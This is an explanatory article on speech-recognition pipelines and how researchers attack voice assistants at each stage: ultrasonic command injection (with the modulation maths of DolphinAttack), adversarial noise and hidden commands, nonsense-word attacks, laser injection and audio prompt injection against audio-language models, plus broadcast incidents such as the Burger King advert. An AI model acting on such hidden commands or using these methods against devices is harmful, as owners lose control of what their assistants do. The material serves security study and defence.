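# How speech recognition turns sound into words, and how attackers exploit each stage

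## What a voice assistant does with a sound, and what an attacker needs

In speech recognition, a computer converts spoken language into text. Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri (released in 2011), Amazon's Alexa (2014) and Google Assistant (2016) also derive a request from the text and carry it out. According to Bispham's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech* (2020), a Microsoft system matched professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded conversations in 2016. The system's word error rate (the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) was 5.9 percent.

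A speech recogniser can match a person's accuracy on ordinary speech while using different parts of the sound. Recognisers also pick up words in sounds that people take for static or babble, or can't hear at all. Since the mid-2010s, security researchers have used such sounds to give voice assistants commands that the assistants' owners don't notice.

### From the microphone to the action

A conventional assistant passes a sound through these stages:

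1. The microphone receives changes in air pressure. It turns them into an electrical signal, which a converter measures thousands of times a second and passes on as a stream of numbers.
2. The wake-word detector receives that stream on the device itself, storing and deleting a short stretch at a time. When a stretch matches the wake word ("Alexa", for example), the device starts sending the audio that follows to the company's servers.
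3. Feature extraction begins with a filter, which drops frequencies outside the range of the voice and passages too quiet to be speech. Software then cuts the rest into frames of about 20 to 25 milliseconds and passes on a short list of numbers for each, its features.
4. The acoustic model receives the features and passes on scores for how well they fit each phoneme. Phonemes are the sound units that distinguish words, and English has about 44.
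5. The pronunciation dictionary spells each known word as phonemes, and the language model scores how likely a sequence of words is, whatever the sound. A search called the decoder combines all these scores and passes on the best word sequence as text.
6. The interpretation stage receives the text and passes on a request that software can use. From "show flights from Boston to New York today" it would extract a subject (travel), an intention (finding flights) and the details (two cities and a date).
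7. The dialogue manager receives the request and selects a response, such as a spoken answer, a web search, a text message or a signal to a lamp.

Many newer systems merge some of these stages. An end-to-end recogniser is a single neural network that converts audio to letters or word pieces without a separate phoneme stage. An audio-language model is a large language model that takes audio directly as input and answers or acts on it.

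The wake-word detector has a much simpler task than the recogniser behind it, since it only has to distinguish one phrase from every other sound. It still makes mistakes, and Bispham mentions an anecdote in which the words "a Lexus" woke Alexa.

### The attacker's problem

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes the attacker's task as a search. Let *f* be the recogniser, *y* the text of the command the attacker wants, and *A* the set of sounds that a person would not recognise as speech. The attacker needs a sound *x* in *A* such that *f*(*x*) = *y*.

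Anyone with access to the recogniser can check the equation by trying the sound and reading the result, but membership of *A* is harder to establish because attackers who already know the words tend to hear them in the noise. Carlini and colleagues therefore paid online workers to transcribe the sounds and compared the transcripts with the real commands. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) later repeated two published attacks of this type and found that the supposedly unintelligible commands remained partly intelligible.

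The target *y* is also hard to reach. Making a recogniser produce one chosen sentence is much harder than making it produce some wrong text, but an attacker who wants a phone to open a particular web page needs the chosen sentence.

A second version of the problem starts from an existing recording. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, define a targeted attack as a search for a small change σ to a recording *x*. The attacker minimises *L*(*f*(*x* + σ), *y*), where *L* measures how far the model's output *f*(*x* + σ) is from the target text *y*, while keeping the size of σ below a limit ε. The altered recording is an adversarial example, an input changed on purpose to make a model produce the wrong output. The limit ε replaces the set *A* here, but only approximately, because two changes of equal numerical size can differ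 a lot in how audible they are.

Bispham sorted attacks by what people hear, reasoning that these categories would stay stable as the technology changed. Four kinds of sound that can belong to *A* matter most here, and each mainly exploits a different part of the chain.

Inaudible sounds exploit the microphone, whose output is not exactly proportional to the pressure on it. Because of this distortion, an ultrasonic signal can leave a copy of a command at ordinary voice frequencies inside the device, before any filtering starts. The copy can therefore pass the filter in stage three, although Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues assumed in *Cocaine Noodles*, an early paper on hidden commands, that the filter would generally stop inaudible sounds.

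Attackers exploit feature extraction and the acoustic model with sounds that people hear as noise. The features keep only part of the original sound, so an attacker can preserve that part and destroy much of what a human listener relies on.

An attacker can use nonsense words to exploit the dictionary and the language model. A recogniser that can only output known words may turn made-up syllables into the nearest plausible sentence, even though a person would notice that they mean nothing.

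Attackers who hide commands inside another recording, such as a song or an unrelated remark, mainly exploit neural recognisers. People hear the song or remark and miss or ignore small changes in the waveform, but the network responds to those changes because it has learned its own mapping from audio to text.

(Strictly, people do recognise an unrelated remark as speech. For this kind *A* has to mean the sounds in which nobody recognises *the command*.)

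*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), a study of newer assistants built on large language models, expands the categories slightly. It separates inaudible attacks from audible ones of low intelligibility, and adds a group in which the command is real speech that the user doesn't understand because of its speed, dialect or language. Whether such a sound lies in *A* depends on who is in the room, since a command in Portuguese is hidden only from people who don't understand Portuguese.

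### What the attacker knows, and how the sound arrives

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which changes to a sound will push the output towards the command. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, so they submit a sound, read the transcription, adjust the sound and try again. Carlini and colleagues point out that the attacker does all this trial and error in advance, so the victim has no chance of noticing it.

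For some years the strongest results needed white-box knowledge. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, found that most targeted attacks required complete knowledge of the model, which limited their use against Alexa or Siri. By 2025 the picture was more mixed. Wen and colleagues list 25 attacks on speech, speaker and video models, of which 13 are black-box, 11 white-box and one in between. (The two surveys cover different sets of work, so this is only a rough sign of a trend.)

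White-box knowledge has also become easier to get. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* describes a May 2026 attack by researchers in China and Singapore that required the target model's full weights, the learned numbers inside the network. This requirement would once have ruled out nearly every commercial product, but companies now build products on models whose weights anyone can download. The attack worked on systems from Microsoft and Mistral.

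The route the sound takes matters about as much as the attacker's knowledge. With file input, the recogniser receives exactly the numbers the attacker computed. Over the air, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up. Both devices weaken some frequencies and strengthen others, the walls add reflections, and other sounds in the room mix in. A delicate alteration may not survive these changes. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) left over-the-air playback to future work for these reasons, and *SoK* counts an attack as weaker if it depends on a particular set of acoustic equipment.

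Distance and background noise limit even sturdy attacks. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, phones failed to register speech when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away or the command was less than 5 decibels above the background. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* reports that Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana recognised only a few unintelligible commands played over the air. The paper attributes this partly to manufacturers having made the devices less sensitive to noisy audio to avoid accidental activation.

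An attack's success rate measured on audio files is poor evidence about a smart speaker in a kitchen, where the sound has to cross a room, but it is better evidence about some newer assistants. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes several ways for outside audio to reach a model without crossing a room. An assistant that takes notes in an online meeting processes every participant's sound, and an agent connected to a messaging service may fetch media from messages and web pages by itself.

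An attacker doesn't need to guess a password to reach a device that listens to a room. Carlini and colleagues call voice a broadcast channel, open to anyone who can make a sound nearby. Bispham says that locks control physical access to a computer and firewalls control network access, but sound is much harder to keep out. Bispham cites a recommendation to keep Echo devices away from doors and windows, and someone has demonstrated opening a house door by shouting to Siri from outside.

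One loudspeaker can also reach many devices at once. Vaidya and colleagues imagined a sound that commands the phones of everyone in a lift, or one that does the same through a television programme. The assistants they studied did not distinguish an owner's voice from a stranger's, so the main safeguard was that the owner could hear an unwanted command and cancel it. An attacker would therefore try to hide the command from the owner.

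### When the assistant acts

An attack that gets through the decoder has produced only a line of text, and the harm comes from the later stages. Vaidya and colleagues suggest that an attacker might make a phone open a web page carrying malware, text or call numbers that charge a fee, or switch to airplane mode and drop off the network. Carlini and colleagues add posting the user's location. Each of these requires the device to be awake, offer the function by voice, and carry it out without a check that the attacker cannot pass.

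"Light Commands", which describes an attack that shines a laser at a microphone instead of playing a sound, identifies a similar risk in any system that uses the same type of microphone and acts on its signal without further confirmation from the user. Microsoft made a related point about the attack of May 2026, Futurism reported. The company said that the study had tested the model directly, and that developers can add further layers of protection when they build an application around a model. That's true, but it makes every developer who uses the model responsible for adding that protection.

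Sometimes the whole chain runs without an attacker. Bispham recounts a 2018 incident in which an Alexa device misrecognized a word in a couple's conversation at home as its wake word. It then misrecognized further words as instructions to send a message, and sent a colleague a recording of the conversation.

### Broadcasts that triggered assistants

In January 2017 a morning show in San Diego ran a story about a six-year-old in Texas who had reportedly ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her family's Echo. An anchor repeated the girl's words on air, including the name "Alexa". Fortune (2017), relying on a local report, wrote that the broadcast woke viewers' Echo devices and led to mistaken purchases.

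The purchases probably didn't happen. Snopes, a fact-checking site, found no viewer who had received an unwanted dollhouse, and when it tried variants of the girl's request on two devices, neither placed an order. Alexa moved towards a purchase only when the request included the word "order", and it then asked for a spoken "yes". Amazon described the same procedure. Snopes allowed that the programme might have woken some devices. If it did, the sound got through the microphone, the wake-word detector and perhaps the recogniser, but the confirmation question prevented a purchase.

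A few months later, on 12 April 2017, Burger King deliberately triggered assistants with a 15-second television advertisement in which an actor playing an employee asked, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Kell (2017) reported in *Burger King’s New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* that a Google Home near the television would answer with the first sentence of Wikipedia's entry on the burger. Google was not involved. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*, devices around the United States responded, and this was probably the first advertisement designed to trigger them. The advertising agency's award entry on the Cannes Lions (2017) site puts the number of devices in the thousands, though the agency had the most reason to exaggerate it.

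Pranksters then changed what the devices read out by editing the Wikipedia entry to list "toenails" and "cyanide" among the ingredients, according to IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*. The advertiser had triggered the answer but didn't control its content.

Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) reports that Google Home soon ignored the advertisement but still answered a person who asked the same question. Google had apparently registered the ad's sound clip, as it does for its own commercials. Because this method relies on people hearing and identifying the recording, it can't block a sound that nobody has reported.

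### The record of covert attacks

Both broadcasts used plain speech. Searches of news, research papers and the wider web up to early December 2026 found no documented case of anyone outside research using a hidden command against a real victim.

The sources that directly address whether voice assistants have been attacked outside the laboratory report no known malicious cases, though none of these sources is a systematic investigation. The security company Sophos, writing about an ultrasonic attack from 2020, said that hacking voice assistants was a laboratory activity and that no real-world attacks were known. The Light Commands team had seen no sign of malicious use of its method. The most recent source, and the weakest, is a personal blog post of 27 November 2026, *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?* In it, Kingsley (2026) reviews the published attacks and finds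 that the only documented covert use of sound on the public is advertising.

That advertising used inaudible beacons, which televisions or shops emit and phone apps pick up to track what people watch and where they go. In March 2016, US Federal Trade Commission staff sent warning letters to 12 app developers about beacon code, and researchers later identified 234 Android apps that listened for such signals. The app's developer has included code to detect the beacon, which carries an identifier rather than a command, so the beacon doesn't fool a speech recogniser.

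A lack of recorded attacks is weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for, say, burglary. Bispham notes that attacks by sound may be hard to trace to a source if the victim doesn't hear them. A stray text message or an open web page also has many likelier explanations. But some assistants log the requests they receive. The Texas family's Alexa log included the girl's question about the dollhouse and Alexa's reply that it couldn't find an answer. A hidden command that the assistant transcribed could leave the same kind of entry.

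## From sound to phonemes to words: one command followed through

A speech recogniser produces the text in an assistant's log through a long calculation. The command "Turn on the light" is short enough to follow through every step in a classical recogniser, which has separate parts for sounds, words and word order. *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2007) describes this design, which almost all large-vocabulary recognisers used at the time.

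Many newer recognisers are end-to-end networks. In August 2026 the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* by Jurafsky and Martin (2026) listed hidden Markov models, the core of the classical design, in an appendix planned for the web only. The classical design is still the better one to learn first because each of its parts does one job, which makes it easier to see what a given attack exploits.

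### From 16,000 samples to 1,300 coefficients

Suppose the command lasts one second. The converter behind the microphone measures the signal 16,000 times in that second, a common rate for microphone speech, and rounds each measurement to a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Capturing a wave requires at least two measurements per cycle, so this rate covers frequencies up to 8,000 hertz (cycles per second).

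These samples differ a great deal between two utterances of the same word. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a survey from the 1990s, gives this variation as the reason for computing features first, although a recogniser could in theory work from the samples directly. The most popular features were mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). Xu's university lecture on the subject, *Thirteen Honest Numbers*, describes them as the standard input to recognisers from 1980 into the 2010s.

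A speaker's tongue and lips move all the time, but the sound stays roughly steady over 10 to 30 milliseconds. The software therefore first cuts the signal into frames of 25 milliseconds (400 samples). It starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds, which gives 100 frames a second, each overlapping the next by 15 milliseconds. It also fades each frame in and out, because a hard cut at the edge would act like a click and spread energy across every frequency.

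A Fourier transform then measures how much of each frequency a frame contains. In effect, the software multiplies the frame, sample by sample, by a test wave of one frequency and adds up the products. If the frame contains that frequency, most of the products have the same sign and the sum is large; otherwise they cancel out. A second test wave, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, detects components that the first would miss because of where in their cycle they start. In the set-up that Xu describes, this step produces 257 values per frame, for frequencies spaced 31.25 hertz apart.

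These values are informative because the shape of the mouth determines which frequencies are strong. The vocal folds produce a buzz with energy at many frequencies, and the throat and mouth amplify certain bands, called formants. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives examples in which the first two formants are at 268 and 2,416 hertz for the vowel of "tea" and at 903 and 1,695 hertz for the vowel of "cat." In "light" the tongue moves during the vowel, so the formants shift from frame to frame.

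People distinguish low frequencies more finely than high ones, and the next step imitates this with the mel scale, on which equal steps sound like equal steps in pitch. A frequency *f* in hertz corresponds to

*m* = 1127 ln(1 + *f*/700)

mels. By this formula the range from 0 to 700 hertz covers 781 mels and the next 700 hertz only 457. The whole upper half of the recording's range, from 4,000 to 8,000 hertz, covers 694. The software places about 26 overlapping bands at equal distances on the mel scale and adds up the energy in each, giving full weight to the middle of a band and little to its edges. The eighth band in Xu's example runs from 645 to 922 hertz and combines nine of the 257 values.

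The software then takes the logarithm of each band's energy, which roughly matches how humans perceive loudness. This also helps when the volume changes. If the speaker steps back from the microphone and the energy in every band falls to a quarter, every logarithm falls by 1.39, so the differences between bands stay the same. Newer neural recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper often stop here and take the logarithms as their input, usually with 80 or 128 bands instead of 26.

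MFCCs need one more step, a cosine transform. Plotted across the frequencies, the logarithms form a curve with broad peaks from the formants and a fine ripple from the pitch of the voice. The mel bands have already smoothed away much of the ripple. The transform compares the curve with a series of cosine waves, from slow to fast, and returns one coefficient for each. The software keeps the first 13, which capture the broad peaks, and drops the rest. If the speaker steps back, the resulting uniform shift changes only the first coefficient. The recogniser loses most of the pitch and other fine detail, so an attacker can alter them freely.

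Thirteen coefficients describe a frame as if it were a still picture, but the way a sound changes also helps to identify it. For each coefficient *c* the software therefore estimates a slope at frame *t* from the two frames on either side:

Δ*c*(*t*) = [*c*(*t*+1) − *c*(*t*−1) + 2(*c*(*t*+2) − *c*(*t*−2))] / 10

If a coefficient takes the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in five successive frames, its slope, or first derivative, at the middle frame is (2 + 8)/10 = 1, a rise of one per frame. Applying the same calculation to the slopes gives the second derivative, the rate at which the slope is changing. With 13 coefficients, 13 first derivatives and 13 second derivatives, each frame has 39 features.

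For the one-second command, the numbers add up as follows:

| Step | Numbers per frame | Numbers per second |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the converter | – | 16,000 |
| Overlapping frames | 400 | 40,000 |
| Fourier transform | 257 | 25,700 |
| Mel bands, then logarithms | 26 | 2,600 |
| Cosine transform | 13 | 1,300 |
| With both derivatives | 39 | 3,900 |

The count goes up at first, because overlapping frames use most samples more than once. By the end of the cosine transform, 1,300 coefficients stand for 16,000 samples, or about one for every twelve. The derivatives triple the count without adding information, since the software computes them from the coefficients. Even so, *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* reports that features of this kind could cut the error rate by about half, apparently because the statistical models of the time made poor use of changes between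 frames.

### Why designers chose phonemes

The recogniser now has to turn 100 lists of 39 numbers into words. The direct method is to model every word from recordings of that word, as some small-vocabulary systems did in the 1980s. This becomes impractical for a large vocabulary because it requires recording enough people saying each word. The CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, an open-source list for English, has about 134,000 word forms.

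Phonemes solve this because a few dozen of them cover every word. In a common notation for American English, the command is:

- turn: *t er n*
- on: *aa n*
- the: *dh ax*
- light: *l ay t*

That makes ten phonemes, eight of them different. Letters would be a poor substitute in English, where *c* stands for one sound in "cougar" and another in "cell". *How Do Computers Understand Human Speech* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) explains that, strictly, a phoneme is the sound a speaker intends and a phone is the physical sound that comes out. Engineers often use the two words loosely, and their counts differ a little. Gales and Young say English needs about 40 phones, not 44.

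Words that share a phoneme can also share training data. A recording of "ten" helps to train the model of *t* that the recogniser will use for "turn", and "my" does the same for the vowel of "light". This matters because recognisers need a lot of examples. On one set of read sentences from the 1980s, four times as much training speech cut the error rate in half. (That set was a favourable case, since its test sentences followed the same patterns as its training sentences. A later experiment on sentences from the Wall Street Journal found no significant gain from doubling the data.)

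The pronunciation dictionary can hold several phoneme spellings for one word, so "the" can have a version that rhymes with "bee" as well as the weak one above. To add a word, someone writes its phoneme spelling into the dictionary, and the software joins up the phoneme models it already has, so no new recordings are needed. The word also has to be added to the language model. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* reports that the error rate for words added this way is about twice the rate for words that were in the training recordings.

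### Why phonemes are hard to find

In a recording of the command, the ten sounds spelled separately in *t er n aa n dh ax l ay t* run together. The 1990s survey gives the example of "grey whales", where the signal has no gap between the words and no clear boundaries between phonemes. The gaps people hear between words are a product of perception. A recogniser therefore has to consider "turn on delight" as well as "turn on the light", since the two differ by only a consonant and a weak vowel.

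Neighbouring sounds also change each other, because the tongue and lips are already moving towards the next position. The vowels of "mood" and "cool" have the same dictionary symbol but sound very different. In "stop that", the following consonant suppresses the small burst of air that normally ends a *p*. Jurafsky and Martin transcribe a telephone conversation in which a speaker saying "they're kind of in between right now" drops the *d* of "kind" and the *t* of "right", and turns the *n* of "in" into an *m*.

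Classical recognisers dealt with this by using a separate model of each phoneme for every pair of neighbours it could have. The *l* of "light" in the command is then "*l* after *ax* and before *ay*". With 40 phonemes there are 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 combinations, though only a few thousand might turn up in practice. Gales and Young describe how the software groups similar combinations by yes-or-no questions about the neighbours, such as whether the next sound is nasal, so that those in the same group can share parameters. According to *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, models that took account of neighbours made about half as many word errors as models that didn't.

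The same phoneme also varies between speakers. In the example above, the first formant of the vowel in "tea" was at 268 hertz, but in a young woman's recording of "she just had a baby", also from Jurafsky and Martin, the same vowel phoneme has its first formant at 540 hertz. Accents make recognition much harder. In a small pilot experiment, a recogniser trained on native speakers of American English made eight times as many errors with four other speakers, whose native languages were Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese and British English. The researchers then adapted the system using two minutes of speech from each of them, which cut those errors to a fifth.

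Speaking speed also varies. The same person may say "light" in a fifth of a second or draw it out to half a second, so a recogniser can't simply compare a new recording with a stored one frame by frame.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model handles variation in speaking speed by dividing each phoneme into states, usually three, which correspond roughly to its beginning, middle and end. At every frame the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, and each option has a probability. Each state also has a distribution over features, which gives a high score to frames typical of that part of the phoneme. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser has only the features and must infer the state at each frame.

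To model the whole command, the software looks up the four words in the dictionary and joins the models of their ten phonemes end to end. This makes a chain of 30 states (ignoring the silence before and after). The software must assign the 100 frames to these states in order, so each state accounts for a little over three frames on average.

The model handles slow speech by repeating states. Suppose the probability of staying in a state from one frame to the next is 0.8. The average stay is then 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 frames, so a vowel with three of these states lasts 15 frames on average, or 150 milliseconds. If someone stretches the vowel to 300 milliseconds, the frames can still fit the same three states, with about ten in each. Every extra frame multiplies the probability by 0.8, so the longer vowel scores somewhat lower, but it is still the same phoneme.

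The score of one particular path through the chain is a product. At each frame the recogniser multiplies by the probability of the move it makes and by the score of the frame in the state it reaches. In symbols, for a path of states θ and features *y*, the score is the product over all frames *t* of

*a*(θ*ₜ*₋₁ → θ*ₜ*) × *b*(*yₜ* in state θ*ₜ*),

where *a* is the probability of the move and *b* is the score of the frame.

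This assumes each frame is independent of the others once the state is known. Engineers knew that real speech doesn't work like that, but they accepted the assumption because it made the calculations manageable. They added the derivatives to the features partly to make up for it.

### Scoring a frame with Gaussian mixtures

The frame score *b* comes from bell curves. In the simplest version, each state has one bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) in the 39-dimensional feature space, centred on the average of the frames that belong to the state. A frame's score is highest at the centre and falls as the frame moves away from it.

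One curve is rarely enough, because differences in sex, accent and individual voice tend to split a state's frames into several clusters. In an invented example with a single feature, half the speakers produce values around −2 and the other half around +2, each group with a standard deviation of 1. A single bell curve fitted to all of them peaks at 0, where few frames lie. It gives a frame at 0 a score of 0.18 and a typical frame at +2 a score of only 0.12.

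A Gaussian mixture uses several bell curves and adds them up with weights:

*b*(*y*) = *c*₁*N*₁(*y*) + *c*₂*N*₂(*y*) + …

Each *N* is a bell curve with its own centre and spread, and the weights *c* add up to 1. With two curves of weight 0.5 centred at −2 and +2, the typical frame at +2 now correctly scores higher (0.20) than the untypical one at 0 (0.05).

A bell curve never reaches zero, so any frame, even one from a cough or a slammed door, gets some score in every state.

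The software can be trained with just the recordings, a transcript of each and the dictionary, so nobody has to mark the phonemes. It starts by giving every state the same curve, based on the average of all the data. For each frame, it then calculates how probable it is that each state in the transcript's chain produced that frame, and recomputes each state's curve from the frames weighted by these probabilities. It repeats both steps with the new curves. Each round improves the fit to the training speech or leaves it unchanged, and about five rounds are typically enough. The procedure can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the starting point affects the result.

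### "Light" against "right"

The acoustic model and the dictionary can now score how well the sound fits any sequence of words. They can't tell that people ask for lights more often than for rights, and this is the language model's job. It breaks the probability of a sentence into steps:

P(turn on the light) = P(turn) × P(on | turn) × P(the | turn on) × P(light | turn on the)

The bar means "given". Classical systems estimated these probabilities by counting word sequences in large collections of text, and usually used only the previous one to three words. In an invented example, "turn on the" occurs 10,000 times, followed by "light" 500 times and "right" 20 times. The estimates are 500/10,000 = 0.05 for "light" and 20/10,000 = 0.002 for "right". A model that used only the previous two words would instead rely on counts of "on the light" and "on the right". Because "on the right" is an ordinary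 phrase, "light" might well lose its advantage.

Plain counting gives zero probability to any word sequence missing from the training text, including many good sentences. Designers therefore slightly lower the estimates for rare sequences and divide the freed probability among sequences that never appeared. With this smoothing, unlikely strings of known words keep a small probability.

The language model has a large effect on accuracy. Engineers evaluate it with a measure called perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words it leaves at each point. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* gives a rule of thumb that errors grow with the square root of perplexity, so cutting perplexity to a quarter should halve the errors.

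What the recogniser ought to find is the word sequence *W* with the highest probability given the sound. That is hard to estimate directly, so the classical design turns it round with Bayes' rule:

P(*W* | sound) = P(sound | *W*) × P(*W*) / P(sound)

The first factor comes from the acoustic model and the dictionary, and the second from the language model. The denominator, the probability of this particular sound, is the same for every candidate *W*. It can't affect which one ranks first, so the recogniser ignores it, as Stanford University's *Speech Recognition* lecture points out. The central rule of the design is therefore to choose the words *W* that maximise P(sound | *W*) × P(*W*).

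Here is the rule applied to the last word of the command, again with invented numbers. In this example, both candidates begin with "turn on the", and the speaker's *l* sounded a little like an *r*.

| Word | Fit to the sound | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.00002 |
| right | 0.0006 | 0.002 | 0.0000012 |

"Right" fits the sound one and a half times as well as "light". But the language model makes "light" 25 times as probable, so the combined odds are about 17 to 1 for "light". If the speaker wants the light on, this corrects the error.

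Real systems bend the rule a little. The fit to the sound is a product over dozens or hundreds of frames and can become too small for a computer to store, so the software adds logarithms instead of multiplying. The two parts also aren't on the same scale. Gales and Young give the working formula as

log P(sound | *W*) + α log P(*W*) + β × (number of words),

where designers find α and β by trial. Typical values of α are between 8 and 20, so the language model counts for far more than it would in the plain formula. The β term is usually negative, and it stops the recogniser from filling a stretch of sound with many short words.

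### Searching without trying everything

Maas (2022), in *ASR*, describes the decoder's task as searching all possible sentences for the most probable one. No system could carry out this search literally, because even for the single sentence "turn on the light", there are about 9 × 10²⁴ ways to spread 100 frames over 30 states in order.

The Viterbi algorithm finds the best of these without listing them. It goes through the recording one frame at a time. For each state it computes the score of the best path that ends there at that frame:

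best(*j*, *t*) = max over *i* of [best(*i*, *t*−1) × *a*(*i* → *j*)] × *b*(*yₜ* in state *j*)

When two paths reach the same state at the same frame, the algorithm drops the worse one, which can never catch up because the model's probabilities for the future depend only on the current state. The algorithm also records which path it kept. At the last frame, it picks the best final state and follows these records back to the start to recover the sequence of states, and therefore the words. For the one-sentence chain, this takes 100 × 30 = 3,000 steps, each comparing at most two paths.

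For the full task, the software connects the chains of all the words in the dictionary into a network. Wherever one word ends, paths can continue into any other word, adding that word's language-model score. This network is enormous, so the decoder prunes it by abandoning, at each frame, paths that score far below the current best. Around the start of the last word, "turn on the light", "turn on the right" and "turn on delight" might all remain, while the decoder would have dropped paths beginning with "banana" long before. Pruning can discard a path that would have ended up with the best score, but the 1990s survey found no significant loss of accuracy from it.

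The decoder can also return more than one answer. Gales and Young describe lists of 100 to 1,000 candidate sentences and a more compact form called a lattice, a network of the words that remain plausible at each point in time. In their example, the candidates for one spoken sentence include "I have it very fine", "I move it very fast" and "I have it veal fine".

### Built for a cooperative speaker

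Speech recognition began with Radio Rex, a toy dog from the 1920s. Sound energy at 500 hertz released a spring that pushed the dog out of its kennel. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Automatic Speech Recognition* that 500 hertz is roughly the first formant of the vowel in "Rex", so the dog seemed to come when someone called its name. Any other sound with enough energy at 500 hertz would also have released the spring.

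A classical recogniser is vastly more selective, but its designers similarly assumed that the speaker would say real words and want the machine to get them right. The search returns the best word sequence under that assumption, without checking whether the sound was speech. P(sound), the term that would measure how ordinary or strange the sound is overall, drops out of Bayes' rule. When a speaker uses a word that isn't in the dictionary, the decoder still looks for the best match among the words that are. According to *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, most systems of the time did nothing special about such words.

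This works well for cooperative speakers, and people make it easier by talking more slowly and clearly to machines than to each other. Jurafsky and Martin list word error rates from around 2023 and 2024 of 1.4 percent for clearly recorded audiobooks, 5.8 percent for telephone conversations between strangers, and 25.5 percent for dinner parties with distant microphones. These tests all use speech. Word error rate is undefined for a sound that contains no words, because it divides by the number of words spoken.

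The language model is there to correct the acoustic model's mistakes. Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith argue in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa* that it does so in a cooperative setting but not in an adversarial one, where it may help the attacker. In the "light" example, once the recogniser has heard "turn on the" in an attacker's sound, it can output "light" even if the rest of the sound is a rather poor match for the word.

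Recognisers have ways to reject a sound. The first is the filter before feature extraction, which Carlini and colleagues call rudimentary because sounds other than speech get through if they have enough energy at the right frequencies. It blocks background noise, such as a refrigerator's hum, better than it blocks sounds designed to get through.

Confidence scores are the second way. The Google speech service that Vaidya and colleagues used returned up to five possible transcriptions with a confidence value for each, or an error if it couldn't transcribe the audio. A device can refuse to act when the value is low. How much this helps depends on what the value measures. In the method Gales and Young describe, the software scales the probabilities of the words competing for the same place in the sentence so that they add up to one. If "light" and "right" were the only candidates, "light" would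 get 0.00002/(0.00002 + 0.0000012), or about 0.94.

Now suppose the sound is a noise that fits both words a thousand times worse. Both products shrink by a factor of a thousand, so the confidence in "light" is still 0.94. The score measures how far ahead of its rivals a word is, and it can be high even when the word fits the sound terribly. A real recogniser has more rivals, including a model of silence, so many noises will produce no words or a low score. The raw fit to the sound is hard to use instead because it is a product over frames, which makes it depend on the utterance's length.

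A confidence threshold therefore rejects many accidental sounds, in which no word stands out. But attackers can test their sounds in advance and keep only the ones that pass.

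## The microphone: commands sent as ultrasound

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) sent ordinary spoken commands to phones and smart speakers as ultrasound, which people can't hear. The microphone turned the ultrasound back into a voice, and the recogniser processed it correctly, so the attack didn't need a strange sound that the recogniser would mistake for speech.

People hear frequencies from about 20 hertz to 20 kilohertz (kHz, thousands of hertz). Many adults can't hear the top of that range but children can, so the DolphinAttack team, at Zhejiang University in China, aimed to stay above 20 kHz. Microphone makers design for the range people can hear. In a phone, a thin membrane moves with the air pressure, and a circuit converts the movement into a voltage. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, a filter removes everything above about 20 kHz, and the converter measures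 what remains. The filter should therefore block ultrasound.

### How a microphone makes ultrasound audible

The membrane and the amplifier come before the filter, and their output isn't exactly proportional to the sound. If *s* is the incoming sound, the voltage that reaches the filter is roughly

*A* *s* + *B* *s*²

where *A* is the ordinary gain and *B* is small. At normal volumes the squared term is too weak to matter. But it grows faster than the sound does: doubling the strength of *s* doubles the first term and quadruples the second. Very loud ultrasound can make it matter.

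Suppose an attacker wants the microphone to record a 1 kHz tone, *v* = cos(2π × 1 × *t*), with *t* in milliseconds. The attacker takes a steady 30 kHz wave, the carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall with the tone:

*s* = (1 + *v*) × cos(2π × 30 × *t*)

Multiplying two cosine waves gives two new ones, at the sum and the difference of their frequencies, each at half strength. The sound in the air therefore consists of a 30 kHz wave at full strength and waves of 29 and 31 kHz at half strength. All three are inaudible, and there is no sound at 1 kHz.

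Squaring *s* multiplies each of these waves by itself and by the others, which again creates sums and differences. The sums lie between 58 and 62 kHz. The differences are 30 − 29 = 1, 31 − 30 = 1 and 31 − 29 = 2 kHz. With the strengths worked out, the low-frequency part of *s*² is

¾ + cos(2π × 1 × *t*) + ¼ cos(2π × 2 × *t*)

The ¾ is a constant voltage and makes no sound. The other terms are the tone the attacker wanted and a by-product at 2 kHz with a quarter of the tone's strength.

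The filter then removes everything from 29 kHz upwards, including the ultrasound that would have shown where the 1 and 2 kHz waves came from. It passes those waves, which are by now indistinguishable from ordinary sound. A later filter that keeps only the speech band cannot remove the copy either, because it is already in that band.

For any *v*, including a whole spoken sentence, the low-frequency part of *s*² is ½ + *v* + ½*v*², so the recording contains the command and some distortion from the ½*v*² term.

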